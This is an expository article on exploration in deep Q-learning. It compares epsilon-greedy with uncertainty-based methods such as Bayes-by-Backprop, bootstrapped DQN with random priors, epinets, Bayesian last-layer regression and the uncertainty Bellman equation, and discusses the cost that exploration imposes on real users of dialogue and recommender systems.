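# Uncertainty-Guided Exploration and Epsilon-Greedy in Deep Reinforcement Learning with Real Users

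## How a deep Q-learning agent explores, and why random actions cost users

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the results of its own actions. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. It sees only the results of actions it has taken, so it must sometimes explore by trying an action that does not currently look best. Taking the action with the highest estimated value is called exploitation. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to estimate these values, which lets the agent generalise to situations it has never met.

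The most common way to explore is epsilon-greedy, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest but, with a small probability called epsilon, picks one at random. A bad random action in a video game loses a few points, and the game can restart, but in a booking assistant or recommender system it affects a real person. The main alternative is uncertainty-guided exploration, in which the agent estimates how uncertain its rating of each action is and uses that estimate to decide what to try. Whether this agent learns faster than an epsilon-greedy one is a separate question from whether it harms users less while learning, and both depend on how Q-learning works.

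### The Q-function and the deep Q-network

At each step the agent observes a state $s$, which describes the situation, and chooses an action $a$. The environment returns a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$. *Efficient Exploration for Dialog Policy Learning with Deep BBQ Networks* (Lipton, Gao and colleagues, 2016) presents an agent that books cinema tickets by conversation. Its state is a list of 268 numbers that record what the customer and the agent have said so far and how many films match. Its actions are conversational moves, such as asking for a date. The reward is 50 if the dialogue ends with a suitable booking and 0 if it does not.

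Asking for the date earns nothing at once, but without it there may be no booking. The agent therefore aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards, in which each step of delay shrinks a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 50 that lies 20 turns ahead counts for about 41 now. The Q-function gives the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards:

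$$Q^*(s,a) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. An agent that knew $Q^*$ would have no need to explore, since the best action in any state is simply the one with the highest value. It has to learn $Q^*$ from experience, and the Bellman equation makes this possible by tying the value of one step to the value of the next:

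$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

Early Q-learning stored a value for every state-action pair in a table, which is unworkable when the state is a screen of pixels or an unfinished conversation. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN), which takes in the state and outputs an estimated value for each action. The DQN learned to play seven Atari games from raw pixels, outperforming all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three.

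Training a DQN means shrinking a squared error. For each remembered step, the network's estimate should match the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the replay buffer, a store of past steps from which training draws random batches. Successive steps of an episode are closely correlated, and random batches break up that correlation. The buffer also lets the agent learn from the same step many times, which matters when each step takes up a user's time. The weights $\theta^-$ belong to the target network, a copy of the main network that is refreshed only at intervals. Without this copy, every update to the main network would also shift the target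 it is trained to match. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes both devices as practical controls on instability, not as a guarantee that learning converges.

The Q-learning loss targets the value of the best policy, no matter which rule chose the actions in the buffer. A designer can therefore change how the agent explores without changing the learning rule.

### Epsilon-greedy and why it became the default

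With $K$ available actions, epsilon-greedy gives each action $a$ in state $s$ this chance of being chosen:

$$P(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} 1-\epsilon+\epsilon/K & \text{if the network rates } a \text{ highest} \\ \epsilon/K & \text{for every other action} \end{cases}$$

The best-rated action gets the extra $\epsilon/K$ because the random draw can also select it. Some textbooks, including *Learning to Play* (2026), exclude the best-rated action from the random draw, but with dozens of actions the two versions hardly differ.

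A new network's estimates are useless, so designers usually start epsilon high and lower it. Mnih and colleagues lowered it linearly from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and held it there for the remaining nine million, so about one decision in seven was random over the whole run. The lecture notes *Exploration* describe the usual practice as a warm-up of wholly random actions followed by a decline from 1.0 to about 0.05. Some schedules go lower. In *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025), the agent runs a simulated children's heart-ultrasound clinic and multiplies epsilon by 0.9995 after each episode, until it reaches a floor of 0.01 at about episode 9,200 of 30,000. The agent makes as many random choices as it would in roughly 2,200 completely random episodes, but they affect no real patients because the clinic is simulated.

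Epsilon-greedy has lasted because it is simple. It has one parameter, needs no model of the agent's uncertainty, and works with any network that outputs a value for each action. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, point out two less obvious advantages. The rule works the same way however well learning is going, so a poorly trained network cannot spoil the exploration that would correct it. It also gives every possible sequence of actions some chance of occurring, which the classical proofs that Q-learning converges depend on. They add that more elaborate methods are often hard to implement and do badly outside the few problems they were designed for. Epsilon-greedy was still the common choice in deep reinforcement learning at the time of *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025).

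### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epsilon-greedy does not account for what the agent has yet to learn. When the agent picks an action at random, it is as likely to pick one that has failed ten thousand times in a given state as one it has never tried there.

To do better, an agent has to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more experience removes it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcomes themselves, which more data does not remove. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, illustrates the difference with a biased coin. Flipping it repeatedly makes someone surer of the probability of heads, but the next flip is as unpredictable as the first. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) uses Tetris as its example. An agent that does not know how the game works has epistemic uncertainty,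 while uncertainty about the shape of the next piece is aleatoric.

In the ticket-booking case, customers will respond differently to the same suggestion, and more data won't change that. But the agent can learn whether asking for the city before the film leads to more bookings. Only this second kind of uncertainty, called epistemic uncertainty, is a reason to explore. An agent that explored wherever results were unpredictable would keep repeating actions it already understood well, because their results vary.

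The distinction is less clear in practice than in the coin example. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reports that researchers have used each term for several different mathematical quantities, so two methods said to measure epistemic uncertainty may measure different things. The paper proposes defining uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from its best available action, given its current beliefs. The reducible part is the portion of that loss that further data would remove. The paper also shows that a popular estimate of the reducible part can be badly wrong when data are limited, which is when an exploring agent most needs it.

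### Regret and sample efficiency

Two yardsticks recur in the research on exploration, and they reward different behaviour. Sample efficiency asks how few interactions an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. Regret asks how much reward it gave up on the way. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in one episode, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $\pi^t$ the policy the agent followed in episode $t$, then

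$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^t) \right)$$

An agent could act at random for a thousand dialogues, learn an excellent policy from the record and score well on sample efficiency, but its regret would be very high because it would have served a thousand people at random. Conversely, O'Donoghue points out that many algorithms guaranteed to quickly reach near-optimal behaviour stop learning once they are close enough, and then lose a little reward in every episode forever. Epsilon-greedy with a fixed epsilon has a similar defect. *Exploration* shows that, for one-step problems, its average regret per round settles at epsilon times the average shortfall of a random action, even after the agent has learned everything it can.

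According to the same notes, regret is mainly a theorist's concern, and sample efficiency is often the more natural measure in practice. This seems right for an agent trained in a simulator. In a live service, every interaction involves a real user, so regret is closer to what the operator should care about. It is still an imperfect measure of what users lose in failed tasks, poor suggestions or time because the agent is exploring, since it includes only losses that lower the reward. In the ticket-booking system, a pointless question that delays the booking without preventing it leaves the reward of 50 unchanged, so regret doesn't include the minute the customer lost.

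### When the environment is a person

Researchers developed most of deep reinforcement learning on problems that can be restarted. An Atari emulator restarts a lost game at once, and the standard theory makes a similar assumption. In O'Donoghue's model, an episode ends after a fixed number of steps and the state resets. Real users can't be reset this way, because a customer whose booking went wrong remembers it.

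Deep reinforcement learning had made its greatest advances on simulated problems, where an agent can fail for free. Lipton and colleagues started from the contrast with dialogue systems that deal with people, where each failure has a real cost. Before release, a dialogue may take up a paid tester's time. After release, a failed dialogue loses business and may damage the service's reputation. They therefore treated computing time as almost free and dialogues as expensive, and did more training on each batch of conversations than was customary. They did not measure these costs, since all of their customers were simulated.

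*Learning from Real Users* (2015) describes two dialogue systems trained live with paid workers recruited online, each starting from a random policy. One learned from 500 dialogues. The other needed about 850 to get 500 usable ones, because it discarded every dialogue in which the worker's verdict on success disagreed with an objective check. Workers therefore held about 350 conversations with a half-trained system that learned nothing from them. *Dialogue manager domain adaptation using Gaussian process reinforcement learning* (2016) compared a system that started from scratch with one that started from a policy learned in simulation, and noted that the second had the advantage of sparing its early users the poor performance of the first. By 2021, *Findings from Experiments of On-line Joint Reinforcement Learning*, by Riou, Jabaian and colleagues, treated controlling the burden that learning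 places on the user as a research challenge in its own right.

Unlike an Atari game, a user can also leave. *Learning with Abandonment* (2018) models patience as a threshold that the system must not cross, and suggests refining this into a budget that each violation reduces. In *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022), the probabilities that a user clicks or departs after a recommendation depend on the user's hidden type. How long the agent can learn about a user therefore depends on how good its earlier recommendations were. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) analyses a related model, in which the system knows the population's tastes but not the current user's type. In that model, the best policy explores for a finite number of recommendations and then stops exploring permanently. These mathematical models do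 not establish how often real users leave, but they identify a loss that regret per episode can miss, since the system also loses all later episodes with a user who leaves.

Evidence from running services is harder to find. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a Facebook system for acting against abusive accounts. Engagement was lower while the system explored a newly added measure, until about day 31. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) reports a common belief that exploration harms users' experience in the short term, but also cites findings that showing people unfamiliar kinds of content can raise their satisfaction over a longer period.

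### How often a random action reaches a user

Small values of epsilon sound harmless, but a conversation has many turns. If each turn is random with probability $\epsilon$, the chance that a dialogue of $n$ turns contains at least one random turn is

$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^n$$

In a 20-turn dialogue with an epsilon of 0.05, the chance of at least one random action is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. It is about 18% at an epsilon of 0.01 and about 88% at 0.1, the final value Mnih and colleagues used for their Atari agent. Over 10,000 such dialogues, a service would expose about 6,400 people to random actions at an epsilon of 0.05 and about 1,800 at 0.01.

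How much a random turn harms the user depends on which action is drawn. The ticket-booking agent of Lipton and colleagues has 39 actions. A few are general moves such as greeting, thanking, confirming or closing the conversation, and the rest ask the customer for a particular detail or state one. Suppose a customer has named a film, a city and an evening. The agent should perhaps ask how many tickets they want, ask about the time, or offer a cinema. A uniform draw is far more likely to produce a second greeting, a question the customer has already answered, the film's age rating, or a goodbye. If five of the 39 actions made sense at that point, 87% of random turns would be mistakes. The Atari games offered between 4 and 18 actions, and a wrong joystick movement lasted a fraction of a second and the next one could often undo it. Many wrong turns in a dialogue are recoverable too, though they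 take up some of the user's time and patience, so the 64% measures how many users meet a random action, not how many bookings fail.

### Two separate complaints

Another objection to epsilon-greedy, besides the harm to users, is that it learns slowly. Dabney and colleagues attribute this to a lack of persistence, because the agent usually returns to its current habits after each random action. With 39 actions and an epsilon of 0.05, the chance of taking a particular sequence of three actions, none of them currently rated best, is about two in a billion. If success requires such a sequence and no step along the way brings a reward, the agent may never find it. Bista therefore rates the rule as simple but weak where rewards are sparse.

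The two complaints call for different remedies. Lowering epsilon directly addresses the first, sometimes without harming learning. In *NFQ2.0* (2025), which studied the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, an agent with an epsilon of zero learned as well as one with 0.1, at least when the reward gave continuous guidance. Lipton and colleagues found that once they had added some successful dialogues to the replay buffer, any epsilon above zero raised an ordinary DQN's regret and left its final performance almost unchanged. Raising epsilon may do little to address the second complaint. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), where a deep Q-learner tuned the settings of a search algorithm, the exploration curves for different values of epsilon were hard to tell apart, and learning still failed to settle.

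Directed exploration does not necessarily resolve both complaints either. Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds, the two main ways of acting on uncertainty, favour actions whose values are uncertain, which early in training includes nearly all of them. Such an agent might need fewer dialogues in total but still give its first few hundred users a worse experience than epsilon-greedy with a small epsilon. Faster learning on a game is therefore evidence that a method addresses the second complaint, but not the first. Both methods also need an estimate of uncertainty, which an ordinary DQN does not provide. It outputs a single value for each action, with no indication of whether that value is based on ten thousand dialogues or none.

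## Estimating how uncertain a Q-network is

To explore where it lacks data, an agent needs a posterior, the probability distribution over possible Q-functions given the data so far. The more the plausible Q-functions disagree about an action's value, the higher the epistemic uncertainty and the more there is to learn about that action. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a neural network of practical size, so researchers approximate it, and each approximation has drawbacks. A usable approximation must narrow as data accumulate and stay wide where there are none. In a task with several steps, it must also reflect the agent's uncertainty about later steps, which several well-known methods do not do adequately.

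### Why the spread of returns is the wrong measure

Distributional reinforcement learning, a popular extension of the DQN, trains the network to output the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. The spread of this distribution measures how much an action's returns vary, rather than how uncertain the agent is about their average. Suppose half of all customers book when the ticket-booking agent offers a late showing, so the return is 50 half the time and 0 otherwise. A distributional network learns two spikes, at 0 and 50, with a standard deviation of 25. That standard deviation stays the same however many customers the agent serves, but the agent's uncertainty about the average return shrinks roughly as $25/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ dialogues, to 2.5 after 100 and 0.25 after 10,000.

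In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) warn that confusing aleatoric and epistemic spread can lead to arbitrarily poor decisions. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) likewise classify the spread that distributional methods learn as aleatoric in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*.

Dropout is another way to get spread that takes little compute, but it fails for a different reason. It switches off random units in a network during training, and some researchers leave it on afterwards and treat the variation in the outputs as a posterior. In 2018 Osband and colleagues proved that this variation stays the same if someone duplicates the whole dataset. The dropout rate doesn't depend on the data, so an agent that has seen a result once gets the same spread as one that has seen it a thousand times. They concede that the proof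 is somewhat contrived, but it shows that nothing in the method makes the spread narrow with experience.

### Bayes-by-Backprop: a distribution over every weight

The most direct approach is to be uncertain about the network's weights. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, replaced each weight $w_i$ with a Gaussian distribution that has its own mean and standard deviation:

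$$w_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \sigma_i^2), \qquad \sigma_i = \log\left(1 + e^{\rho_i}\right)$$

A standard deviation has to be positive, but gradient descent can make a parameter negative. Training therefore adjusts $\rho_i$, and the formula for $\sigma_i$, known as the softplus function, turns it into a positive number. A $\rho_i$ of 0 gives a standard deviation of about 0.69, and a $\rho_i$ of −5 gives about 0.007.

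Let $\theta$ now stand for all the means and all the $\rho$ values, and $q(w \mid \theta)$ for the distribution over weights that they define. Training looks for the $\theta$ that brings $q$ as close as possible to the true posterior, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{F}(\mathcal{D},\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\left[\,q(w \mid \theta)\,\|\,p(w)\,\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q(w \mid \theta)}\left[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\right]$$

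The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and $p(w)$ is the prior, the distribution over weights that the designer chooses before seeing any data. The left-hand term therefore penalises $q$ for differing from the prior, and the right-hand term rewards weights that fit the data. With ten dialogues in the buffer, the penalty dominates and the weights stay uncertain. As the buffer fills, the fit to the data counts for more, and the distributions of the weights that matter become narrower.

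Each training step draws a random number $\varepsilon_i$ from a standard Gaussian for each weight and sets $w_i = \mu_i + \log(1+e^{\rho_i})\,\varepsilon_i$. The algorithm then computes the loss for these weights and adjusts $\mu_i$ and $\rho_i$ to lower it. Because the randomness comes entirely from $\varepsilon_i$, the gradients for both parameters are the usual backpropagation gradients, scaled and shifted. The method doubles the number of parameters. The agent obtains one plausible Q-function by drawing one set of weights and running the network as usual.

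Lipton, Li and colleagues (2017), in *BBQ-Networks*, a later version of the work on the ticket-booking agent, put this network inside a DQN. They started every mean at zero and every standard deviation at the prior's, so that the untrained agent explored uniformly at random. With one draw of weights per batch, training ran at about the speed of an ordinary DQN. They also had to decide how to compute the Bellman target, because the target network now holds distributions instead of fixed weights. One option is to draw weights $\tilde{w}$ from the target network, and the other is to use its mean weights $\tilde{\mu}$:

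$$y_{\text{sampled}} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \tilde{w}), \qquad y_{\text{mean}} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \tilde{\mu})$$

Lipton and colleagues preferred to compute the targets with the mean weights. Early in training, sampled weights vary so much that they make the targets noisy and slow learning. They also reasoned that the targets may not need uncertainty, because the agent needs it only for exploring.

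That reasoning is open to question, because an exploring agent needs to know about uncertainty at later steps, and the targets are the only route by which that information could reach earlier ones. Sampling the targets does not solve the problem either. Consider a state $s_1$ that always leads to $s_2$ with no reward in between. Let $Y$ be the agent's uncertain value for $s_2$, with mean $\mu_Y$ and variance $\sigma_Y^2$, and let $X$ be its value for $s_1$. If training draws $X$ and $Y$ independently and penalises the squared difference, the expected loss is

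$$\mathbb{E}\left[(X-Y)^2\right] = (\mu_X - \mu_Y)^2 + \sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2$$

The loss is lowest when $\mu_X = \mu_Y$ and $\sigma_X = 0$, however large $\sigma_Y$ is. The correct value of $s_1$ is exactly as uncertain as that of $s_2$, but training drives $\sigma_X$ to zero. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, who give this example, note that most variational methods for reinforcement learning use this loss. In Bayes-by-Backprop, the prior term stops $\sigma_X$ from reaching zero, but the remaining spread has little to do with what the agent doesn't know about $s_2$.

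The method has other weaknesses, even in one-step problems. It treats the weights as independent of one another, and critics often say that such approximations underestimate uncertainty. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, add that it learns its representation of the problem and its uncertainty together, in the same weights. An agent that must act while it learns therefore relies on both before either is reliable.

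### Bootstrapped heads and random priors

Statisticians have long measured uncertainty by refitting. In the bootstrap, they draw several random resamples of a dataset, fit a model to each and see how far the fits disagree. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, applied this to Q-learning. Their network has a shared body that processes the state and $K$ separate output branches, called heads, each with its own full set of Q-values. For each episode the agent draws $K$ random flags and stores them in the replay buffer with the experience. Flag $m_k$ is 1 if head $k$ may learn from that experience and 0 if not. Head $k$ then minimises

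$$L_k(\theta) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{D}} m_k^{(i)} \left( r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s'_i, a'; \theta^-) - Q_k(s_i, a_i; \theta) \right)^2$$

and the variance of the $K$ values for an action serves as the estimate of its uncertainty.

Head $k$ appears on both sides of the subtraction. If one head values $s_2$ at 20 and another values it at 40, their targets for $s_1$ are also about 20 and 40, so the heads come to disagree about the earlier states on the path to $s_2$ too. This is how Bootstrapped DQN avoids the failure that affects independent draws.

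With ten heads, the implementation ran about 20% slower than a DQN on a single machine. Some of the savings in computation reduce the differences between heads that the method relies on. A shared body makes the heads more alike than separate networks would be. Restricting each head to part of the data slows training, since a head that learns from half of the experience needs about twice as many updates. On Atari the proportion made little difference, so Osband and colleagues set every flag to 1 and trained all ten heads on the same data. The heads then differed only in their random starting weights and separate targets. The researchers found this surprising and warned that random starting weights would not be enough in every setting.

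Until the ticket-booking agent makes its first successful booking, every return it has seen is zero. Heads that start from different weights all learn to fit those zeros, and they may also predict zero for untried actions. If they do, the spread of their predictions vanishes for actions the agent knows nothing about. Resampling cannot prevent this, because every resample also contains only zeros.

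In 2018, Osband and colleagues proposed adding a fixed random function to each member of the ensemble:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_{\theta_k}(s,a) + g_k(s,a)$$

Here $f_{\theta_k}$ is a trainable network, and $g_k$ is a second network with fixed random weights. Training adjusts $f_{\theta_k}$ until the sum of their outputs fits the data. Suppose an action's return in the data is 10, and the random networks of two members output 3 and −2 for it. The trainable networks learn to output 7 and 12, so both members predict 10. For an action without data, training doesn't make the trainable networks cancel the random ones, so the members usually disagree. Some members will also give the untried action a positive value even if the agent has never earned a reward, which gives the agent a reason to try it.

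The random functions act as a prior. Osband and colleagues proved that, for a linear model with Gaussian noise, one can draw an exact sample from the posterior by taking a random function from the prior, adding fresh noise to the observed outcomes, and fitting the remainder with a suitable penalty on large weights. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, but dropout and independent variational fitting do not sample correctly from the posterior even in this simple setting.

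A designer has to choose how large the random functions' outputs should be relative to the rewards. If the outputs are too small, the ensemble members agree too soon, and if they are too large, the agent needs a lot of data to cancel them. The random functions also enter the Bellman targets, where Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, found that they act like noise in the reward. An ensemble of $K$ separate networks needs $K$ times the memory and computation of one network. More members give better estimates, but these requirements limit most users of the method to ten or fewer.

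### Epistemic neural networks and the epinet

An ensemble can also be seen as a single network with an extra input that selects a member. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) generalizes this idea. An epistemic neural network computes $f_\theta(x,z)$, where $x$ is the ordinary input and $z$, the epistemic index, is drawn at random from a fixed distribution. If the output changes with $z$, the network lacks data about $x$. For an ensemble of $K$ members, $z$ is a whole number from 1 to $K$. In other epistemic neural networks, $z$ can be a list of Gaussian random numbers, and each draw gives another plausible function.

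Judging such a network requires checking its joint predictions, those for several outcomes together, as well as its single predictions. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example that can be pictured as a recommender with 100 items. Users are known to like each of 99 items half of the time, at random. Either everybody likes the last item or nobody does, with equal probability. The correct prediction for a single recommendation is 50% for every item, so single predictions can't distinguish the last item from the others. But if the same item is recommended twice, the chance of two successes is 25% for each of the 99 familiar items and 50% for the last one, because its first result determines its second. Only the last item is worth exploring, and a network can identify it only if its joint predictions are accurate.

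The epinet is a small network that gives any existing network this ability. Osband and colleagues add its output to that of the existing network, which they call the base network:

$$f_\theta(x,z) = \underbrace{\mu_\zeta(x)}_{\text{base network}} + \underbrace{\sigma^L_\eta\left(\mathrm{sg}[\phi_\zeta(x)],\, z\right)}_{\text{trainable}} + \underbrace{\sigma^P\left(\mathrm{sg}[\phi_\zeta(x)],\, z\right)}_{\text{fixed and random}}$$

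The features $\phi_\zeta(x)$ are numbers the base network has already computed, such as the outputs of its last hidden layer. The fixed part $\sigma^P$ serves the same purpose as the random functions in an ensemble. It makes the output vary with $z$ from the start, and the trainable part $\sigma^L_\eta$ learns to cancel that variation wherever there are data. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training the epinet does not change the base network's features, which made the results more reliable on new inputs.

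In a Q-network the base part supplies the average Q-values, and the loss is the DQN's squared error averaged over draws of $z$:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} f_{\theta^-}(s',z)_{a'} - f_\theta(s,z)_a\right)^2\right]$$

The target and the estimate use the same $z$, so each draw of $z$ behaves like one head of bootstrapped DQN, and uncertainty about later states can propagate to earlier ones.

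An epinet needs less computation than a hundred separate networks because the base network processes each input once, and only the small added parts run again for each new $z$. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) averages 1,000 draws for every prediction, which is practical because its epinet is several orders of magnitude smaller than the base network. In Osband and colleagues' image-recognition tests, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of them. The reduction in computation depends on the size of the base network, so a dialogue agent with one or two hidden layers has less to gain, since ten heads on a shared body already add little computation.

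Epinets are sensitive to the scale of the fixed random part. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* deals with this by letting the agent act completely at random for 100 steps and using the results to set the scale. This does no harm on a benchmark, but in a live service it would mean five 20-turn dialogues of entirely random moves, unless the operator could set the scale from old logs.

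An epinet's uncertainty estimates also depend on which features it receives. By its last layer, a network has discarded information it did not need for its average prediction, and an epinet that receives only last-layer features can't recover it. Zhu and Van Roy (2023), in *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems*, considered this a drawback for recommendation, where much depends on how a particular user and item combine. Their architecture also uses earlier representations of the user, the item and their interaction to estimate uncertainty.

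### Bayesian linear regression on the last layer

All of these methods approximate the posterior by training something extra. For linear regression with Gaussian noise no approximation is necessary, because the posterior has an exact formula, and the last layer of a DQN is linear. It computes each Q-value as $Q(s,a) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$, where $\phi(s)$ is the list of features from the layer before and $w_a$ is a list of weights for action $a$. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar (2018), in *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks*, therefore train the rest of the network in the usual way and compute a posterior for $w_a$ alone. It is a Gaussian with covariance and mean

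$$\mathrm{Cov}_a = \left(\frac{1}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}\Phi_a\Phi_a^\top + \frac{1}{\sigma^2} I\right)^{-1}, \qquad \bar{w}_a = \frac{1}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}_a\,\Phi_a\, y_a$$

The matrix $\Phi_a$ has one column of features for each remembered step on which the agent took action $a$, and $y_a$ lists the Bellman targets for those steps. The designer sets $\sigma_\epsilon^2$, the assumed noise in the targets, and $\sigma^2$, the prior variance of the weights. The variance of a Q-value is $\phi(s)^\top \mathrm{Cov}_a\, \phi(s)$.

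If there is a single feature that always equals 1, and both variances are 1, the variance of the Q-value after $n$ steps is $1/(n+1)$. It is 1 with no data, 0.1 after nine steps and 0.01 after 99, so it works like a count of how often the agent has tried the action. With hundreds of features, the formula in effect counts how often the agent has tried the action in similar states, with similarity defined by the network's features.

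Updating the Bayesian DQN's posteriors takes little computation, because the agent does it only at intervals and inverting a 512-by-512 matrix takes less than a second. Each action needs its own matrix, so a network with 512 features and the ticket-booking agent's 39 actions would store about ten million numbers. The inversion becomes demanding at larger scales, and Zhu and Van Roy judge it intractable for many real recommender systems.

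Riquelme and colleagues describe a version for contextual bandits, called neural linear, that also learns how noisy the rewards are. Given a noise variance $\sigma^2$, its posterior for an action's weights $\beta$ is

$$\beta \mid \sigma^2 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \sigma^2\Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (X^\top X + \Lambda_0)^{-1}, \qquad \mu_t = \Sigma_t(\Lambda_0\mu_0 + X^\top Y)$$

Here $X$ holds the features, $Y$ the rewards, and $\mu_0$ and $\Lambda_0$ describe the prior. The noise variance has an inverse-gamma posterior that narrows with each observation. The regression updates immediately after every new result, while the network retrains only after a batch of results. This separation addresses the criticism of Bayes-by-Backprop because the uncertainty is exact for the current features even when those features are only partly trained.

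However, it is exact only if those features are right. If the network has not yet learned to tell a group booking from a booking for two, thousands of bookings for two will make the agent look certain about groups. The features also change during training, so older results gradually lose their meaning. For this reason, Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018) give old data less weight in a similar regression in *Successor Uncertainties*.

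Neural linear suits one-step problems, but it has a more serious fault when there are several steps. The regression treats each Bellman target as a noisy measurement of a fixed quantity, but the target includes the network's own estimate of the next state's value, and the formula ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. After a thousand visits to $s_1$, the variance there is close to zero, even if the agent has barely explored the states that follow.

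### The uncertainty Bellman equation

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, fill this gap by treating uncertainty as Q-learning treats reward. The value of an action includes the value of what follows it, and so should its uncertainty:

$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\bar{P}(s' \mid s,a)\,u(s',a')$$

The local uncertainty $\nu(s,a)$ covers only the immediate reward and the next state. $\bar{P}$ is the agent's average estimate of the probability of each next state, and $\pi$ is its policy. The discount factor is squared because $u$ is a variance, and multiplying a quantity by $\gamma$ multiplies its variance by $\gamma^2$.

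For example, suppose a booking agent can ask which city the customer is in, and this always leads to a point where it can suggest a cinema. It has asked about the city thousands of times, so the local uncertainty of asking is 0. It has seldom suggested a cinema, and the variance of that action's value is 16. If the policy always suggests a cinema next and the discount factor is 1, the recursion gives asking about the city an uncertainty of $0 + 16 = 16$. An agent that relied on local uncertainty would have no reason to explore by asking about the city, and might never reach the point where it can suggest a cinema. If the policy suggested a cinema only half of the time and otherwise took an action with no uncertainty, the uncertainty of asking would be 8.

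Now suppose that asking about the city also has a local variance of 9. If the two sources of uncertainty are independent, the total variance is $9 + 16 = 25$, so the standard deviation is 5. Many older methods give the agent a bonus at each step in proportion to the standard deviation, and those bonuses add up to $3 + 4 = 7$. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that over $H$ equally uncertain steps the bonuses overstate the uncertainty by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. An agent would have to try a ten-step route ten times as often as a one-step route before the two bonuses were equal, even if the short route was better.

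They prove that, for a fixed policy, $u$ is never smaller than the true posterior variance of the Q-value if average rewards lie within known limits and the agent never returns to a state within an episode. Adding the step number to the state satisfies the second condition in any task of limited length. When the agent can keep a table of states, $\nu$ for a given state and action is at most a constant divided by the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state.

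For a deep network, O'Donoghue and colleagues take the local uncertainty $\nu$ from the last-layer regression and train an extra output to predict $u$. The target for this output at each step is $\nu$ plus $\gamma^2$ times its own prediction for the next step. Its gradients do not reach the shared layers, so training it does not affect the Q-values. The system runs about 10% slower than a DQN. They call the method a heuristic because Atari states can recur, the policy changes throughout training, and $\nu$ is itself an estimate that ignores any error in the features.

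The bound can also be loose. Luis and colleagues traced the excess in the tightest earlier version to chance. When outcomes are random, some of what that version counts as ignorance is variation that more data would not remove. They derived a recursion whose solution equals the posterior variance exactly, provided that the agent's uncertainty about one state's transitions is independent of its uncertainty about another's and that no state recurs. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) states its local term for Q-values:

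$$u_{\text{local}}(s,a) = \mathbb{V}_{s',a' \sim \bar{p},\pi}\left[\bar{Q}(s',a')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\mathbb{V}_{s',a' \sim p,\pi}\left[Q_p(s',a')\right]\right]$$

$\mathbb{V}$ stands for variance, $p$ for one plausible model of how the environment responds, and $\bar{p}$ and $\bar{Q}$ for the averages over all such models. The left-hand term is the total variation in the next value, from both ignorance and chance. The right-hand term subtracts the average amount due to chance. In a small example by Luis and colleagues, the true variance at the starting state was 15.7, and the earlier bound gave 21.3. The bound equals the true variance when the environment and the policy are both deterministic. Customers are not deterministic, so in a dialogue the overestimate would persist until the agent had little left to learn. However, the exact version requires the agent to learn a set of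 plausible models of its environment, which a DQN does not need.

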